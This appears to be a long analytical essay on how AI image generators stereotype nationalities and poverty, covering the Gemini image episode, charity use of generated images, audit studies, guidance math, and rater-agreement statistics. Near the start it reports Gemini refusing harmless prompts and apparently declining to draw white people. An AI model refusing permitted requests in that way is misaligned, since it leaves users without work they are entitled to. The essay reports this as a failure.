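In February 2024, Google showed what can go wrong when a developer corrects pictures without enough regard for what they depict. About three weeks after its Gemini app became able to draw people, users began sharing historically inaccurate pictures of people it had made. Gizmodo (2024) describes outrage over Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

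The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

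Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before pictures of people returned, but he would not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive. Google began restoring pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users.

Google was adding people, so the episode is not a pure case of removing a cue, but it supports the third view in two ways. An image of a Black man in a Nazi uniform misrepresents Black people as well as German history, because it puts a member of a group the Nazis persecuted among the persecutors. The refusals were closer to removal, because a system that treats a group as too sensitive to draw leaves it out completely, and few members of the group are likely to feel respected by that.

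Raghavan's explanation depends on a distinction between open prompts, which should return a range of people, and prompts that name a type of person or a cultural or historical context, which should return what the user asked for. This distinction resolves the Viking case but helps much less with "a Pakistani man", which names a cultural context but doesn't specify whether he has a beard. Accurate images for that prompt would also show a range of men, and Raghavan does not discuss how a developer should choose that range.

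### Generated poverty in aid campaigns

Aid organisations have argued for decades about how to show poor people. Critics use "poverty porn" to describe pictures that display suffering to raise money. Image generators made such pictures cheap to produce, and it was hard to stop the early generators from producing them.

According to the Ethox Centre, a bioethics institute at Oxford, Arsenii Alenichev and two colleagues asked Midjourney 5.1 in 2023 for images of Black African doctors and traditional healers caring for sick white children. The prompt "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism" produced a white doctor helping Black children. The team got hundreds of pictures that repeated the tropes it was trying to reverse. Midjourney 5.1 is long out of date, but in this test even explicit requests did not reliably prevent stereotyped images.

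Alenichev and colleagues later named Amnesty International, Plan International, Charity Right and the World Health Organization among the organisations that had used generated images. They explain that these images are attractive because a photoshoot can cost thousands of dollars and take days to arrange, whereas generating a picture takes minutes, requires nobody's consent and exposes no vulnerable person.

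Amnesty gave the last of these reasons in 2023, when it defended its pictures of police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests. The pictures, which it had labelled as AI-generated, included one of riot police holding a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. Deccan Herald (2023) notes that the flag's colours were in the wrong order and the police uniforms were outdated. Amnesty replied that it had wanted to protect protesters from possible state retribution, and it withdrew the pictures so that the criticism would not distract from its message. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes the main worry as Amnesty's credibility, and few people would think the remedy was to stop showing police violence.

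With poverty, the worry is more often about what the picture suggests. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) named the problem "poverty porn 2.0". Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, responded that using AI could be defended as a way to save money during unprecedented funding cuts, but that returning to the old stereotypes was "deeply worrying". *AI Images and Ethics* (2025), a reflection by the Dutch aid organisation Mensen met een Missie, rejects the defence that the pictures show no real person, because they still present the Global South as permanently held back by poverty.

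The largest count comes from the University of East Anglia, where researchers collected 171 generated images from 17 organisations. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images (about 30 per cent), and nearly 70 per cent of all the images were meant to look like photographs. The researchers conclude, in a report quoted in Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026), that AI is recreating "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability". The count alone cannot establish that, because a charity that fights hunger has to show hunger somewhere, and 30 per cent is not obviously too much for such organisations. Establishing a trope requires evidence of how the pictures show poor people and whether viewers ever see the same places in any other way.

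Some people in the sector think charities have already become too careful. Moysey (2026), in *Safeguarding and the responsibility to bear witness*, argues that they now avoid difficult images and dilute their language until audiences can no longer see how severe a crisis is. She calls some of this caution "a kind of paternalism", because it holds back stories that people on the ground are choosing to share. Moysey works for an agency that advises charities on their communications, and one of her concerns is that cautious appeals raise less money. Still, if someone chooses to be photographed in a destroyed house, an editor who leaves him out to protect his dignity is doing something he didn't ask for. Her point about choice is probably the third view's best argument.

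But Moysey is not writing about AI, and her argument does not extend to generated pictures, because no real person chose to tell their story through an invented child. A charity can defend such a picture on grounds of cost or privacy, but it can hardly claim that the picture bears witness.

The rules that followed deal mainly with honesty. Guidance from the UK's Fundraising Regulator, which Civil Society (2025) dates to December 2025, requires a person to check AI-generated content for accuracy, fairness and legality before a charity uses it in fundraising. It also recommends that charities publish an AI policy, particularly if donors could mistake generated people for real ones. It does not describe what a fair picture of a poor person would look like. Fairpicture's *The Fair Imagery Manifesto*, a voluntary pledge, is stricter. Its signatories promise not to circulate AI images that rely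 on harmful stereotypes, and to reserve AI for things like icons and diagrams rather than use it to depict real people or events.

British donors may well prefer the stricter rule. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,097 people in the UK, in which 69 per cent opposed using AI to make fictional stories or images of the types of people a charity helps, and 12 per cent found it acceptable. These are potential donors' views, and people who would otherwise have to pose for the camera might answer differently. If generated people were banned, charities would still have to decide which photographs to use, as they did before AI.

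### Variety instead of removal

One can agree with the third view that removing the cues misrepresents the group and still reply that hardly anyone in the workshops wanted them removed. PK-11 and the Kashmiri participant both objected to seeing the same thing in every picture. A more varied set, in which bearded men and veiled women still appear, would address that objection.

Most of the disagreement disappears at this point, but "more variety" is still too vague for a developer to follow. Suppose again that one Pakistani woman in ten wears Western clothes. If the pictures follow the population, 10 in every 100 will show such a woman. PK-11's request would raise that to 25, and a developer who wanted as much variety as possible would choose 50. A traveller who wants to know what to expect is best served by 10, while a textbook publisher who wants pupils to see that both kinds of clothing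 exist might reasonably prefer 25.

PK-11's request could also mean either that some pictures should show women in Western clothes or that every grid of four should include one. If each picture independently has a 25 per cent chance of showing a woman in Western clothes, nearly a third of grids will contain none. For 95 per cent of grids to contain at least one, the chance would have to be about 53 per cent, so most of the pictures would show what may be a small minority. A developer can avoid this by reserving one place in each grid. But four places are too few once people also ask for a clean-shaven man, a village, an upscale market and somebody from Gilgit, and reserving places doesn't help a user who wants a single picture.

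Alenichev and colleagues doubt that such adjustments are enough. They expect corrections to datasets and algorithms to bring short-term comfort while hiding the millions of real photographs the models learned from, and they would prefer that money go to local photojournalism. It is possible to do both, though, and new photographs will take years to outnumber the old ones.

Qadri and colleagues point out that AI researchers and anonymous raters currently choose the mix, often knowing little about the places shown. Qadri's team wants developers to work out the standards together with the communities. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), from Bond, the UK network of development organisations, similarly recommends that the people a charity depicts help write the prompts and approve the final images.

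This would be an improvement, but it would not settle the disagreement. The workshop discussions did not always reach consensus, and PK-1's ambassador is as Pakistani as she is. If a company consults only people who speak English and have a free afternoon, it may get the clean pictures she was arguing against. Publishing the intended mix would at least let people who weren't consulted see what the company had decided and object to it.

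## How often image generators produce these cues, and why

Researchers have counted roads, hats and signs of wealth in many thousands of generated pictures, mostly from models released between 2022 and 2024. They found large differences between the pictures of different countries. It is harder to tell how far the pictures depart from reality, because few of the researchers had real figures to compare them with.

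### Roads, houses and signs of wealth

For GeoDiv, Basu and colleagues generated 160,000 pictures with four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev. The prompts asked for a photo of one of ten everyday things, such as a car, a house or a cooking pot, in one of 16 countries. Each model made 250 pictures of each thing in each country. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer questions about images, to record details such as the type of road. Among the pictures of cars, 77 per cent of those for Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, while 85 per cent of those for the United States showed paved roads.

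The right figure for Nigeria is hard to determine. If 70 per cent of a country's roads, by length, were unpaved, and a kilometre of paved road carried ten times as many cars as a kilometre of unpaved road, only about 19 per cent of the cars would be on unpaved roads. A generator that put 77 per cent of cars on dirt roads would roughly match the share of roads that are unpaved but greatly overstate the share of cars on them.

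Gemini also rated how wealthy each picture looked, from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury), and how well maintained the main object was. Basu and colleagues measure the variety of such ratings with this formula:

diversity score = (exp(H) − 1) / (number of possible answers − 1)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the pictures are spread over the answers. It is the sum of each answer's share times the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. Exp(H) is the effective number of answers. It is 1 if every picture gets the same answer and 5 if the pictures are spread equally over five answers.

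Suppose 10 per cent of the pictures of some country look impoverished, 70 per cent look poor but not destitute, 20 per cent look moderately wealthy, and none look richer than that. H is 0.230 + 0.250 + 0.322, or about 0.80, and exp(H) is about 2.23. The score is (2.23 − 1) / 4, or about 0.31. The table compares this set with one that has the same percentages in reverse order and with an even spread.

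| Invented set | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Diversity score | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| Mostly rich | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Even spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 3.0 |

The poor set and the rich set get the same score because the formula ignores the order of the answers, so Basu and colleagues also report the mean rating.

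The researchers considered whether the ideal set should look affluent or cover the full range of economic conditions, and chose the full range to promote inclusivity. A perfect score therefore requires as many scenes of luxury as of destitution, whatever the country is like. They did not compare the pictures with real incomes. If a country's streets were split 10, 70 and 20 percent across the three economic levels, an accurate set of pictures would score only 0.31.

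Gemini's wealth ratings averaged 2.31 for pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia and 3.53 for pictures of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The first three countries are in fact poorer, so without real figures nobody can tell how large the gap should be, or whether their pictures are "disproportionately impoverished", as Basu and colleagues call them. Gemini's ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries shown (a correlation of 0.76 for wealth), but the ratings for Nigeria are less certain because the researchers could not find participants from Nigeria or Turkey.

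The evidence that the sets are too uniform is better, because Basu and colleagues also scored GeoDE, a collection of photographs that people around the world took for researchers. The objects in GeoDE scored 0.60 for variety of appearance, compared with 0.44 in the generated pictures. The gap was wider for variety of upkeep, where GeoDE scored 0.61 and the four models averaged 0.34. In wealth, however, the real photographs were only slightly more varied than the generated ones. The narrow range of wealth may therefore partly reflect the subject matter, since photographs of objects such as cars and cooking pots rarely show extreme wealth or poverty.

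FLUX.1 made nearly everything look polished. Its pictures had a mean wealth rating of 3.82, compared with 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it scored only 0.15 for variety in upkeep. Its pictures resemble the "very clean" ones that some participants in the Pakistan workshop did not want, though someone offended by dusty streets might prefer them.

People who live in the places shown also complain about how poor they look in generated pictures. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected more than 26,000 pictures that university students in Ghana, Nigeria and India had flagged as harmful. In the comments from Ghana and India, which the researchers analyzed more closely, some students complained that streets, homes and workplaces looked poor and dirty. Some also objected to pictures that linked Pakistani men and Kashmiris with violence. The students were looking for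 failures and submitted only those, so the collection can't show how often they occur.

Rastogi and colleagues add that poverty appeared even when a prompt suggested high social status. Their example, a boy in the Indian state of Jharkhand going to high school to study physics, is weak, since poor children study physics too. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports a clearer case, in which Stable Diffusion could still depict poverty after users added the word "wealthy". Nobody needs income statistics to see that the generator is failing to follow the request in this case.

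### Hats, robes and flags

In October 2023, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, published an analysis of 3,000 Midjourney pictures. Its journalists used five prompts for each of six countries and made 100 pictures per prompt. Of the pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, nearly always over 60, and 92 showed a turban or similar headwear. A sombrero or similar hat appeared in 99 of the 100 pictures of "a Mexican person".

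All 100 pictures of "an American person" included a US flag, and no picture of any other nationality included a flag. The flags are no more realistic than the sombreros, though Americans may not find them insulting. This pattern suggests that the generator tends to add whatever marks a nationality most clearly, even for a rich country with abundant photographs online.

The turban figure is very different from the one in OASIS, where Stable Diffusion 2 put turbans on only 2.2 per cent of the Indians it depicted. Prompt wording may explain part of the gap, since the OASIS prompts specified "a photo" and Rest of World's did not. Without that word, Midjourney may have been more likely to produce a dramatic portrait. In any case, such a figure applies only to one generator and one prompt.

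Some of the Midjourney pictures of Indian people were implausible. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Rest of World that many of the men looked like a sadhu, a type of spiritual guru, but that their clothes were "excessive and atypical" even for a sadhu. A couple of the other pictures showed people in feathered headdresses like those of Native Americans.

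Researchers call this kind of exaggeration exoticism when it concerns features that look strange or colourful to outsiders. Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with people from different Indian subcultures and identified exoticism as a harm (*Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, 2024). Their definition stresses the over-representation of a few features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate detail.

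Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the exaggeration persists when the activity changes, in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. They asked Stable Diffusion for people from 16 countries doing activities such as cooking, hiking, playing golf and buying groceries, with 25 pictures per prompt. They used CLIP to measure how similar these were to pictures of a person from the same country generated from prompts that mentioned no activity. A high score means that the activity made little difference to the picture.

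The average was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia and 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It was highest for Papua New Guinea, at 0.88. Images of people from Papua New Guinea showed them shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing, while images of British people showed them in aprons to cook and white clothes to play tennis.

CLIP compares whole pictures, so the scores may also reflect faces and backgrounds, although the researchers checked the pictures and judged that clothing explained the pattern. A high score does not always mean the pictures are wrong. Sudan scored 0.81, and many of the people in its pictures wore white robes and turbans, which the researchers acknowledge are common there. A man who wears a robe at home, at work and at the shops should look much the same in all three pictures. Everyday dress does not explain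 the pictures of Egyptians, however, because some showed people cooking or flying on a plane in the striped headcloth of the pharaohs.

The same thing happened to minorities within richer countries. Ghosh and colleagues got caps when they asked for Americans in caps, but Indigenous Americans still appeared in feathered headgear. They also found that the images showed Muslim Indians in religious headgear in settings where people often take it off, which is similar to the Pakistani complaint about prayer caps at a political protest.

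### Starting from stereotypes that people hold

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) checked whether generated pictures matched an existing list of national stereotypes. They first removed descriptions that a picture can't clearly show, such as "kind", which left 385 of 1,994. Then they generated 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators who did not know the nationality marked which descriptions fitted each picture, choosing from a mix of stereotypes about that nationality and random descriptions.

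On average, the stereotyped descriptions were three times as likely as the random ones to fit the pictures, and for Nigerians they were 27 times as likely. "Poor" fitted about half of the pictures of Bangladeshis.

A high ratio doesn't prove exaggeration, because an accurate generator could have one too. Suppose that 60 per cent of the men in a country have beards and that "bearded" is on the list of stereotypes about them. If an accurate generator shows beards in 60 per cent of its pictures of these men, and the random description is "elephant", which fits 2 per cent of the pictures, beards will be 30 times as likely to appear as elephants. The finding shows only that the pictures resemble what people already believe.

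In a second test from the same study, Jha and colleagues compared pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a Bangladeshi person", with pictures from prompts that added a stereotyped or a non-stereotyped description. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain pictures were closer to the stereotyped ones than to the non-stereotyped ones. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" also looked much like those of "a poor Bangladeshi person", whereas rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. A generator that makes a rich Bangladeshi look poor has failed to follow the prompt. The plain prompt's result is open to argument, because the average Bangladeshi may be closer to poor than to rich.

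Porikli and Porikli (2025) took the opposite approach in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*. They prompted for a type of person or place and recorded who or what appeared. Labellers judged that 98 per cent of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for "terrorist" prompts looked Middle Eastern. For FLUX.1, the paper's table gives 67 per cent, but its text puts both models above 90. Prompts for attractive places, such as a beautiful town, produced Western settings 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent in Google Image Search. The search results suggest that the web offers more variety than the generators used, though they don't measure what share of beautiful towns are Western.

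### Newer generators and longer stories

In August 2026, Park, Min and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, which tested more recent commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. They took their prompts from an existing test of bias in AI-written text. Each prompt described two people who differed in, for example, religion or age, without saying which of them had some trait or did something. The researchers asked for each scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. They counted a picture as biased if it matched the stereotype, counter-biased if it reversed it, and neutral if it did neither.

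Across the four commercial generators, about 26 per cent of photographs were biased, compared with roughly 36 per cent of storyboards and 44 per cent of comics. Park and colleagues conclude that stories bring out biases that are less visible in single photographs.

But the detailed results suggest that the generator may be no more inclined towards stereotypes in comics than in photographs. With English prompts, 17 per cent of the photographs from Nano Banana 2 were biased, 10 per cent were counter-biased and the rest were neutral. For comics, the figures were 45 and 36 per cent. Among pictures that weren't neutral, the biased share fell from 63 per cent in photographs to 55 per cent in comics. A comic has to show who did what, so fewer comics are neutral, and readers still see many more stereotypes in them.

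The two open models in the study, FLUX.1 and SDXL, produced almost no biased pictures, and about 94 per cent of their results were neutral. This was largely because they followed the instructions poorly. A generator that can't draw two distinct people in a described scene will rarely assign the wrong role to either, so the low rate of bias is not a reason to prefer these models.

The percentages combine seven categories, including disability and physical appearance, so they don't measure how often GPT-Image-2 puts a beard on a Pakistani man. But the examples do include familiar cues, such as skullcaps on Jewish characters and, repeatedly, worn-out clothes or military-looking accessories on North Korean defectors. Biased pictures were about seven percentage points more common with Korean prompts than with English ones, and some of the Korean scenes looked excessively traditional. Writing the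 prompt in the language of the people shown evidently doesn't reliably prevent an outsider's view of them.

### Who writes the captions

One explanation for these uniform sets is that visitors name a country in their posts more often than residents do. A woman in Lagos who posts a picture of her new car has little reason to write "Nigeria", because her friends know where she lives. A tourist who photographs a battered taxi is more likely to name the country. If this is typical, a model learns what "Nigeria" looks like mainly from visitors' photos, because most photos taken by Nigerians aren't labelled with the word.

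Some evidence from captions fits this. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined captions that mention any of 20 common things in three large collections of web images. In Re-LAION, a version of the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, 55 per cent of the English captions gave no location. The share was 67 per cent for cars but 17 per cent for hotels. Hotel owners write for strangers who need to know where the hotel is, whereas car owners often have no such reason to give a location.

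Other results from the same study count against a simple version of this explanation. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48 per cent of the English captions that gave a location, and foreigners probably did not write most of those. South America's share was 1.8 per cent in English and 26.4 per cent in Spanish, so people who live in a region probably name places there. However, they may be naming cities, which the researchers counted towards the country. A model might learn little about the word "Nigerian" from a caption that says "Lekki", a district of Lagos.

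The closest evidence on photographers comes from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. For *Flickr Africa* (2023), Naggita, LaChance and Xiang searched the site for the names of 54 African countries and kept pictures with location data. Foreigners had taken most of the African pictures whose photographers they analysed, while locals had taken most of the pictures for a few European countries.

We would expect this if visitors are the ones who name the country, but the finding doesn't quite test that idea. Naggita and colleagues relied on where photographers said they lived, so a Ghanaian in London who photographed her parents' house would count as a foreigner. They also searched by country name, so they missed pictures by people who never wrote the country's name. A better test would take pictures from one city, divide them by whether the caption names the country, and compare the photographers and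 what they photographed.

The Flickr pictures came mainly from places in the middle of each country's range of wealth, not the poorest areas. If visitors' pictures make a country look poor, the reason may be what they photograph rather than where they go.

Annotators and developers can also influence the captions and the choice of images. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University told Rest of World that annotators asked to label people by country rely on stereotypes, and may more readily call a black man "Nigerian" if he is in traditional dress. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the data for DALL-E 2, it removed more pictures of women than of men, and the generator then drew more men. OpenAI later adjusted the weighting to compensate. Filtering could also explain the missing women in the Pakistani pictures, though nobody has shown this.

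Skewed training photographs can't be the whole explanation, because the generated pictures are less varied than the photographs. In the caption study, Basu and colleagues compared real images from the training collection with 250 pictures per country and object from Stable Diffusion 1.3, and found that the real images were 2.7 times as varied. Most generated pictures looked reasonably realistic, but hardly any of the real images had a close match among the generated ones. The generated Indian cars, for example, tended to be old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed many kinds of car.

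Some of this gap comes from how the images were compared. The prompts were all "photo of a car in India" or similar, and the generator often produced a close-up, whereas people's photos on the web show cars at weddings, in showrooms and in traffic. But a close-up can show a new car as easily as an old one, so the prompts do not explain why the Indian cars looked so old.

### How guidance exaggerates differences

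A common setting called guidance could account for part of this narrowing. Its purpose is to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + strength × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

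At guidance strength 1, the software uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At strength 3, it moves three times as far in the direction the prompt suggests. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, stresses the importance of guidance and presents a technique that allows much higher strengths than earlier systems used.

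In an idealised case, the effect on a detail such as a beard follows from its odds:

guided odds = (odds with prompt)^strength / (odds without prompt)^(strength − 1)

Suppose 70 per cent of the men a model draws before guidance have beards when the prompt is "a Pakistani man", and half do without the prompt. The odds of a beard are then 7 to 3 with the prompt and even without it. Guidance at strength 3 raises the odds with the prompt to 343 to 27, so the share of bearded men rises from 70 to 93 per cent. Real generators follow this formula only roughly, but it shows why a model that had learned the right share could still draw too many beards.

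The result depends heavily on how common beards are without the prompt.

| Bearded without the prompt | Bearded with the prompt | Bearded at guidance strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 14% |

Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a group from pictures in general, rather than whatever is common in the group. If beards are equally common with and without the prompt, guidance doesn't change their share, and if they are less common with the prompt, guidance makes them even rarer.

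Ordinary clothes become too rare in the pictures for the same reason. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent of the men in a country wear shirts and trousers, compared with 80 per cent of men in pictures in general. At strength 3, only about 17 per cent of the generated men would wear them. This would help explain why a Pakistani participant found no Western clothes at all in the pictures of a protest. It also fits the flags in Midjourney's pictures of Americans, since flags are rare in portraits generally and presumably more common in those with "American" in the caption.

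None of the audits described here varied the strength of guidance while keeping everything else the same, so it is unknown how much guidance contributes to these stereotypes. This would be easy to test with an open model. If the number of beards rose steadily with the strength of guidance, guidance would be one cause. Guidance can't explain every cue, however. Pharaohs' headcloths probably appear because many captions with the word "Egyptian" describe ancient Egypt, and guidance would at most make that error more frequent.

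Economists have proposed a very similar account of stereotypes in people. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, argue that when people think about a group, they give too much weight to the traits that are most common in it relative to a comparison group. One of their examples is the belief that the Irish have red hair. By their figures, only about 10 per cent of Irish people do, but that is ten times the share worldwide. They say such a stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because it exaggerates a real difference.

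The formula for guidance greatly exaggerates this difference between groups. If 10 per cent of Irish people and 1 per cent of others have red hair, a guidance strength of 2 would give red hair to 55 per cent of the Irish people pictured, and a strength of 3 would give it to 93 per cent.

Which features seem distinctive of a group depends on whom it is compared with, as much for a generator as for a person. Someone in Lahore who compares Pakistanis with Afghans may not think of beards as especially Pakistani. A generator in effect compares Pakistanis with everyone in its training pictures, and nearly half of the places named in the English captions are in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The features that set Pakistanis apart in such a collection are likely to be those a British or American viewer would notice first. The generated pictures could therefore reflect an outsider's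 view even if Pakistanis had taken every training photograph of Pakistan.

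## Whether members of a group agree about what a cue means

A Pakistani who objects to a picture of a bearded man may be speaking for most Pakistanis or only for himself. The focus groups and workshops in South Asia do not show which, because the researchers did not count how many participants shared each reading. *Back to the Communities*, by Kiden, Peter and colleagues, has better evidence because its researchers asked small groups from eight countries to judge pictures of their own country one by one, and measured how far the members of each group agreed.

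### Eight countries and 312 pictures

The study covered Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda, and the research team included people from each country. The team wrote 13 prompts, on subjects such as a person, a breakfast, a school and a birthday party, and ran each one three times per country in Google's Gemini app, producing 39 pictures per country and 312 in total. Team members judged the pictures of their own countries and recruited 16 outside evaluators to do the same, so each country had about three judges.

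The judges first wrote down what they expected the pictures to show. They then recorded whether each picture contained stereotypes and whether it had demeaning connotations. They also used five-point scales to rate things such as its coherence and their own satisfaction.

They found stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures and thought half of those were also demeaning. The prompts probably raised the share with stereotypes, because four of the 13 asked for something "typical" or "traditional", such as a typical family, and a cliché is a fairly reasonable response to that.

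Judges from different countries differed widely in how many pictures they found demeaning. The Ugandan judges called 60 per cent of their pictures demeaning, objecting to thatched huts and to the rural poverty shown even for Kampala. One pointed out that a Ugandan house in 2025 need not have a grass roof. Nigerian judges found only 3 per cent demeaning. The Swiss judges found stereotypes in every picture but considered none demeaning.

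Judges in five of the groups (Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda) said repeatedly that the clothes belonged to their culture but were overdone. The clothes had too much pattern or didn't match what people of that age or region wear now. In the Pakistani pictures, the shalwar kameez looked like a theatrical costume, and a Ugandan judge called the kitenge, an African print fabric, "overly exaggerated".

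Counting garments would miss this, because a shalwar kameez would count as correct whether it was suited to an office or a stage. But the complaint is largely factual, and someone who holds the fact-matching view could check it against photographs of what people wear to work. The complaint is also one of the study's more reliable findings, since it doesn't depend on the three or so people from any one country.

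### What the agreement scores mean

Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often judges disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

A score of 1 means the judges agreed perfectly, 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict, and a negative score means they agreed less than that.

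*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into two categories, 0 and 1. They differ on four of the ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.400. Of their twenty answers, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1. Two answers drawn at random from the twenty would differ 44.2 per cent of the time (2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19)), so the expected disagreement is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or about 0.10, which is low because Meg and Owen would have agreed on nearly as many items by chance.

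A common rule of thumb calls for an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. On whether pictures were demeaning, alpha was 0.19 among the Irish judges, 0.18 among the Mexicans, 0.09 among the Ugandans, 0.05 among the Kazakhs, 0.00 among the Nigerians and −0.22 among the South Koreans. Among the Swiss it was 1.00. The Swiss appear to have agreed perfectly, and these other groups hardly at all.

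The Swiss score of 1.00 for demeaning pictures means much less than it seems to. Every judge answered no to every picture, so the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance are both zero. Calculating alpha then requires dividing zero by zero, which is undefined, and reporting the result as 1.00 is a convention. The judges did all give the same answer, but this doesn't show whether they would agree on which pictures were demeaning if some were. If three judges each rated all 39 pictures, changing one of their 117 answers to yes would have lowered alpha from 1.00 to exactly 0. The Swiss score of 1.00 for stereotypes has the same weakness, because every answer there was yes.

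The Nigerian score is misleading in the opposite direction. The table shows estimates of how often two judges from the same country gave the same answer, assuming the percentages are averages over the judges.

| Country | Pictures called demeaning | Alpha | Two judges gave the same answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 60% | 0.09 | 56% | 52% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 0.00 | 94% | 94% |
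| Switzerland | 0% | 1.00 (by convention) | 100% | 100% |

The Nigerian judges agreed far more often than the Ugandan judges did, despite their lower alpha, because they nearly always said no. The Ugandan result is more troubling because the judges, as a group, found 60 per cent of the pictures demeaning but barely agreed on which ones. That figure therefore doesn't represent a distinct set of images that Ugandans in general find insulting.

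Some of the disagreement may be about what "stereotypical" means. *CuRe* (2025), a test of how generators depict cultural objects, asked workers to rate separately how stereotypical and how offensive each picture was. In a pilot, the workers interpreted "stereotypical" so differently that the researchers added examples. The Irish judges may also have interpreted it differently, since they agreed fairly well on whether the pictures reflected real life (0.73) but not on whether they contained stereotypes (0.01). A score that low could also arise if they saw stereotypes in nearly every picture, for the same reason as in Nigeria.

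### Splits by sex, age and residence

Kiden and colleagues looked for reasons why members of the same group disagreed. In the Nigerian group, a woman found a picture of "a person in Nigeria" demeaning and rated her satisfaction at 2 out of 5. The two men did not find it demeaning and rated theirs at 4 and 5. She was the only woman in the group and the only member who still lived in Nigeria, so the difference could be due to her sex, where she lived or her personal taste.

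In the South Korean group, only the youngest judge found several pictures demeaning. This judge objected to faces with double eyelids, which they thought reinforced a harmful preoccupation with looks in South Korea. The researchers suggest that younger Koreans may be more sensitive to this. In the example they print, the two people who did not object were both 57, and the one who did was a member of the research team. Someone who studies how AI misrepresents cultures may notice more than other people of the same age.

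One judge who differs from the other two can produce the South Korean score of −0.22, so the score need not reflect disagreement throughout the group. Alpha would be −0.22 if one judge called 22 of the 39 pictures demeaning and the other two called none demeaning.

Irish judges who lived abroad reacted more negatively to the repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness than those who lived in Ireland, and connected them with slights they had experienced abroad. Living abroad could plausibly make people more sensitive to such pictures, which fits the Indian woman who was tired of questions about slums. But there were only one or two Irish judges in each group, and in the Nigerian case the person who objected was the one living at home.

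The Irish and Pakistani groups, which consisted of women in the same age range, had the highest average agreement across all seven questions (0.42 and 0.53). Kiden and colleagues conclude that similar people tend to agree more. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which collected 10,911 judgments of generated pictures across ten countries, likewise notes that a more diverse set of raters can lower agreement. A researcher could therefore get a higher agreement score by recruiting five friends from one university, but they would represent their country less well than a more diverse group.

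### Clichés that a country makes for itself

The Swiss judges saw stereotypes everywhere but took no offence. They explained both reactions by saying that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. Their response supports the distinction Corvi and colleagues draw between stereotyping a group and demeaning it, since the judges found the pictures stereotyped but not demeaning.

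Many other countries resemble Switzerland in this. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) examined stories instead of pictures, and asked annotators how offensive the stereotyped details were. The average rating was neutral or inoffensive for 42 of 61 countries. The other 19 were mainly in Africa and West Asia. This resembles the contrast between Uganda and Switzerland, though the Nigerian judges in the Gemini study don't fit the pattern.

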